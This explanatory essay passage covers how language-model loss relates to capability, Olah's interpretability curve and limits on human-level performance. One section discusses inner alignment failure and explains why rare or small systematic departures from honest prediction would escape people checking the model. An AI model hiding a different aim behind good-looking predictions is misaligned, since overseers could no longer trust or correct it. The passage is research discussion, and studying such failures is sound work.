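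Lower loss probably goes with greater skill in models because both have the same causes. Adding parameters, text or training time makes a model better at predicting stock phrases and at reasoning, while people's skills have other causes.

The invented text of 1,000 tokens shows how this works if we add a larger model to it:

| | 20 tokens that need reasoning | 980 other tokens | Loss | Probability of the right token where reasoning is needed |
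|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7 bits each | 4 bits each | 4.06 bits | 0.8% |
| Larger model | 3 bits each | 3.7 bits each | 3.69 bits | 12.5% |
| Person | 1 bit each | 5 bits each | 4.92 bits | 50% |

The larger model saves 374 bits over the whole text, 294 of them on the easy tokens, so almost four fifths of the fall in loss has nothing to do with reasoning. Yet ranking the two models by loss would also rank them correctly on reasoning. Across dozens of models like these, loss would correlate strongly with reasoning ability.

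On a straight line through the two models, surprisal on the reasoning tokens rises by 10.7 bits for every bit of loss. At the person's loss of 4.92 bits, the line predicts a surprisal of about 16 bits, or a 1 in 75,000 chance of the right token, whereas the person's actual chance is one in two.

A number can be a good measure of ability within one group and useless outside it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes with reading ability because both increase with age, but we wouldn't conclude that an adult with small feet reads badly. The analogy with loss is not exact, since larger feet don't help anyone read, whereas better reasoning accounts for part of a lower loss.

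People are more capable than language models with similar loss, for two reasons. They have read and heard far fewer words than current models train on, so they know far less about which phrases are common on the web. They also learn to reason largely by talking, watching, handling things and going to school, most of which does little to help them predict the next word of a web page.

Lowering the loss in training did produce capable models, because developers lowered it by making models larger and giving them more text, and because harder improvements in prediction made up more of the remaining gains as the easy ones ran out.

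### What would count against this explanation

If the explanation is right, models trained on similar text should be about equally capable when their losses are equal, but models trained on different text need not be. The explanation would be hard to defend if models trained on very different text all showed the same relationship between loss and capability. A given loss would then seem to indicate the same capability in any predictor, and people would be a strange exception.

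Huang's result looks a little like that, since the 31 models came from many organisations. But these organisations all drew heavily on the same kinds of public text, so the models' training probably varied less than you would expect from so many developers.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, come closest to a proper test. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training, and compared models that differed in one respect: the training text, the tokenizer, the design, the size, the context length or the training settings. For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. They related the two with a formula from *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), which covered only one design of model:

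task loss − E(task) = K × (text loss − E(text))^κ.

The two Es are the lowest losses that a model could reach with that training text, so the formula relates how far the model's loss on a task is above its minimum to how far its loss on text is above its minimum. The researchers estimate the constants K and κ from the data. If κ is 1 and K is 2, for instance, a model whose loss on text is 0.5 bits above the minimum has a loss on the task that is 1 bit above the minimum.

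Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the design usually moved it slightly, and changing the model's size, context length or training settings hardly moved it. The four models below have 417 to 421 million parameters, and each had trained on about 8 billion tokens. Both losses are averages over five collections, probably in nats per token.

| Design | Training text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on test answers |
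|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| Llama | C4, general web pages | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | 3.58 | 4.04 |

Llama and Mamba have very different architectures, but after training on the Pile they have the same text loss and almost the same task loss. They matched less closely after training on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, where Mamba predicted text slightly worse but did better on the tests. The Llama models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu also have the same text loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model does far better on the tests. All of its advantage comes from exam-style questions, and the C4 model is slightly better on two tests of common sense. The FineWeb-Edu model also does better on the tests than both Pile models, although the Pile models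 predict ordinary text better.

This is what the explanation predicts, and it suggests that loss is a fair measure for comparing models with similar training text, even if their designs differ. The main weakness of the test is that a model's loss on the correct answers can fall without the model getting more answers right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve closely, although the model never did better than chance.

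Fang's work on long documents doesn't fit the explanation well. Across the models Fang tested, ordinary perplexity was a poor guide to how well they used distant text, so easy tokens and tokens that need distant context don't always improve together. This may be because developers often extend a model's context separately from the rest of its training, so its ability to use distant text depends on things that don't affect its other abilities.

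A direct test would measure loss separately on the easy and hard tokens of the same text, across many models trained on the same data. No published study seems to have done this, or to have included people in the comparison. If larger models improved only on the easy tokens and still got better at tasks, the explanation would be wrong.

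## What a better-than-human predictor implies about the model's workings

A model that predicts text better than people do must be using something that people lack. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues cared about this because they work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation. If a model's predictions rest on patterns that people don't know, researchers may find that computation hard to recognize, let alone explain.

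### Olah's curve

They had in mind a graph by Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic study of how neural networks work inside. Evan Hubinger summarized Olah's opinions in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah commented on the post that the summary was pretty accurate.

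The graph shows how easily people can understand models of increasing strength. Very simple models are easy to understand, since anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Larger ones are harder. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached about human level, and then to get harder as they moved on to concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people.

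Olah hoped that people could still learn the alien concepts with effort, and he expected the effort to grow as models improved. He had already learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from ordinary image classifiers. When someone asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any person, he said he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack.

Shlegeris and colleagues point out that language models are already better than people at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on, so a researcher should expect a model to know more about a text than the researcher does. In the comments on the 2022 post, one co-author argued that if models were only about as good as people at prediction, we might hope to find mostly familiar concepts inside them. But even small models predict better than people, so the co-author concluded that they probably contain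 alien concepts.

This inference depends on which human level the graph refers to. GPT-Neo-125M predicts the next token better than people do, but it can do almost nothing else that people can. By Olah's theory, its concepts should be confused because it is too small. The model should be hard to interpret whether its concepts are confused or alien, but a larger model should be easier to understand if they are confused and harder if they are alien.

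People can also understand features they lack. If much of a small model's lead comes from knowing how often writers use particular phrases, many of its extra features would be facts such as "recipe pages use 'for' more often than 'until' after 'simmer'". Nobody has counted this, but anyone would understand it. The attention heads that copy from earlier text also give GPT-2-small a recall no reader has, and one sentence can describe what they do. The difficulty with features like these would be their number. Olah allowed for this too, since he thought a full translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system.

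The graph has weak support. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later, noted that the main evidence was that stronger image classifiers seemed to have more human concepts. Researchers didn't know how the networks built those concepts. When they searched widely enough for the image that most activated a given neuron, they often got an unrecognizable picture. Filan added that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. For example, neuroscientists can't identify people's concepts from the wiring of their brains.

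Oh and Linzen found that models' fit to reading times rises and then falls, much like Olah's graph. But in one of the studies behind that result, most models fit best after about two billion tokens of training, when a model is still far from human level at anything except prediction. The measure also covers only a model's output probabilities, so a good fit doesn't mean that the model's internals are easy to understand.

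### A test of interpretability tools

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether tools that look inside a model help to predict what it will do. A system called CHIVE ran thousands of investigations of a model's behaviour, each with experiments that changed the prompt and measured the effect. An AI agent then read a transcript and a claim that a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, and judged whether the claim was true. The experiment had already established the answer. An invented example of such a claim is that the model would have agreed to a request if the user hadn't mentioned a deadline.

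Some agents also had a tool for reading the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. One kind of tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time, so that researchers can try to label each one. No agent with a tool did better than an agent with only the transcript.

We would expect this result if the model's features were too alien for the tools to make sense of, but there are more ordinary explanations. The transcript may already contain most of the relevant information. The agent has presumably read an enormous amount of text, and may be good at guessing how a model will react to a change in wording. Testing Olah's graph would require using the same tools on a series of increasingly capable models, which this experiment wasn't designed to do.

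Hubinger suspected that the fall at the end of the graph comes from having an unaided person do the interpreting, and that a person working with AI systems might keep up. Here an AI system did the interpreting, and the tools still didn't help it.

### Whether the model is trying to predict

After playing the comparison game, a commenter on the 2022 post wrote that models are so much better than people at prediction that people can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is really trying to predict the next token or doing something that only looks like it. This worry is called inner alignment failure, where training produces a system with a different aim from the one the training rewarded.

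People can measure how well a model predicts even if they predict worse than it does. A short program can look up the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and this works on a news story from this morning as well as on the training text. So the commenter's claim that the problem arises outside the training set is too pessimistic for ordinary text. If a model had mostly stopped predicting and was doing something else, its loss would rise sharply, and even someone who is bad at predicting tokens could see it.

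Rare departures are much easier to miss. Suppose that once in every 10,000 tokens, a model assigns the right token a probability of 1% when its best estimate would be 50%. This adds 5.6 bits to the loss on that token but less than 0.0006 bits per token on average, which no one would notice.

Small, systematic biases are also hard to detect. Suppose writers use two words equally often in some context, and a model gives them 60% and 40%. This error raises the model's average loss there by only 0.03 bits. A person generally doesn't know that the true odds are even, so they can't tell whether the 60% is a bias or reflects knowledge of how people write. Here the commenter is right that the gap in predictive skill matters. A stronger model could check a weaker one, but the strongest model can't be checked this way. And when a model writes its own text, there is no true next token to score it against.

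Even perfect checking of a model's predictions wouldn't reveal what the model is trying to do, though. "Trying to predict" can mean that the network's calculations add up to good predictions, or that the network represents prediction as a goal and chooses its output to reach it. Another network might predict well only as a means to something else. All three could produce the same probabilities on every text anyone has tested. If people were better predictors than the model, they could point out more of its mistakes, but they still couldn't tell which description was right when it made none. So the commenter's conclusion is mostly true, but human weakness at prediction is only a small part of the reason.

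*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that post-trained assistants also steer, because reinforcement learning shapes their outputs. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word, but it will often steer towards another punchline because its training discouraged swearing. People can notice this without predicting text better than ChatGPT, since most of them know how the joke ends. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that training on prediction alone would probably lead to steering eventually. If it did, the steering would be harder to spot, because nobody would know in advance what to look for.

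### Whether human text caps ability at human level

Some people conclude from how language models are trained that the models can't become smarter than the people who wrote the text. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* reported hearing skilled Google engineers say that even a huge network must stop at human level because the internet is only human-level.

Yudkowsky argues that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it. The list of products and their prime factors is one example. His simplest example is a person who, when asked to make up random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This takes no skill, because anything the person says is something a person would say. A mind that heard the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the person had posted on social media, might give "mongo" a probability of 20%,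 which is a surprisal of 2.3 bits. A predictor that knew only that some invented word was coming, and considered a million of them equally likely, would have a surprisal of about 20 bits.

Yudkowsky isn't claiming that GPTs have reached that level. He argues that a predictor can always lower its loss by understanding more about the writer, even when the writer was talking nonsense. Such a predictor could also imitate that person perfectly, mistakes included, without being as limited as the person. He concludes that, because the models' training task is harder than being a human, it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

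The researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that prediction has no ceiling at human level, but thought the comparison of difficulty was confused. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison between brains and language models. Kulveit thought people and models really differ in what they have to predict and the resources they have for it. A model with limited capacity wouldn't use any of it to guess "mongo". He also distinguished random mistakes, which are hardly worth predicting, from systematic ones, which are often easiest to predict by going through the same faulty steps as the person. On that account, some of what a good predictor learns would look a lot like human thinking.

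Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had suggested the rough approach for the comparison game, replied that the loss alone doesn't determine what kind of thinking the model does. He agreed that GPT is best seen as a predictor and would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting it.

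Christiano's test is to ask a model about an unfinished news story in two ways. It can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict the words of a person who reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second answer is better, the model got some of its ability by copying steps that work for people and also work when a model carries them out. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, with direct prediction drawing on the unspoken knowledge about news stories that models have absorbed. But he thought copying people's reasoning was the better way to use a model for most economically valuable work.

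He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction says much about real models. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program that wins a third of its games, the rate for random play, hasn't learned to break the encryption, so the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence that the program is capable.

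Qingxiu Dong's experiment with mathematical texts fits Christiano's distinction well, because the kind of reasoning that solves problems made predictions worse until the team trained the model to use that reasoning for prediction.

### What the gap between people and small models adds

The token game supports Yudkowsky's premise that being a person and predicting what people write are different tasks. The human players predicted other people's writing worse than a model with about a billion parameters did. Yudkowsky argued from what perfect prediction would require, but people already fall short of the level that developers reached years ago with small models.

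A model can exceed people at prediction long before it exceeds them in capability. GPT-Neo-125M beat every player at guessing tokens, yet it can't hold a story together. This weakens a conclusion that people might draw from his argument, that a model which beats people at the training task should be able to do what people do. That would follow if the training task were harder than being a human in every sense, but beating people on loss doesn't show how close a model is to passing them at anything else. Christiano guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task, and the small models show that a model can beat people at prediction without reaching human performance on the human task.

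Small models may predict better than people but reason worse because they acquire the two skills differently. They can't have learned to predict better than people by copying human thinking, since no person they might copy predicts that well. That part of their skill must have developed because it improved prediction, and it seems to consist largely of knowledge about wording. Reasoning is easier to learn from people, since some of them reason in writing, but small models copy it poorly.

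A model can predict better than people and still produce only human-level output. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called titotal argued that a future GPT trained only on chess games between people would predict Magnus Carlsen's moves very well but lose badly to a chess engine, because it is trained to play as people play. Tom Shlomi replied that a good enough predictor could play better than people if the training games named the winner first, because a user could then start a game by stating that White wins.

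Telling the predictor that White wins improves its moves, but only modestly. Suppose that in some position people playing White choose the obvious move 90% of the time and win 40% of those games, and choose a better move 10% of the time and win 80% of those. The better move then appears in 18% of the games White won. Told that White wins, a perfect predictor would play it 18% of the time instead of 10%, and would still usually play the obvious move. The model's probabilities contain the information that the second move is better, but extracting it takes more than asking for a likely continuation.

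A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that the limits of a model trained only to predict human text were no longer a practical question by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data and other kinds of training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a correct solution even if no person would have written it, so human text sets no upper limit on what a model can learn this way.
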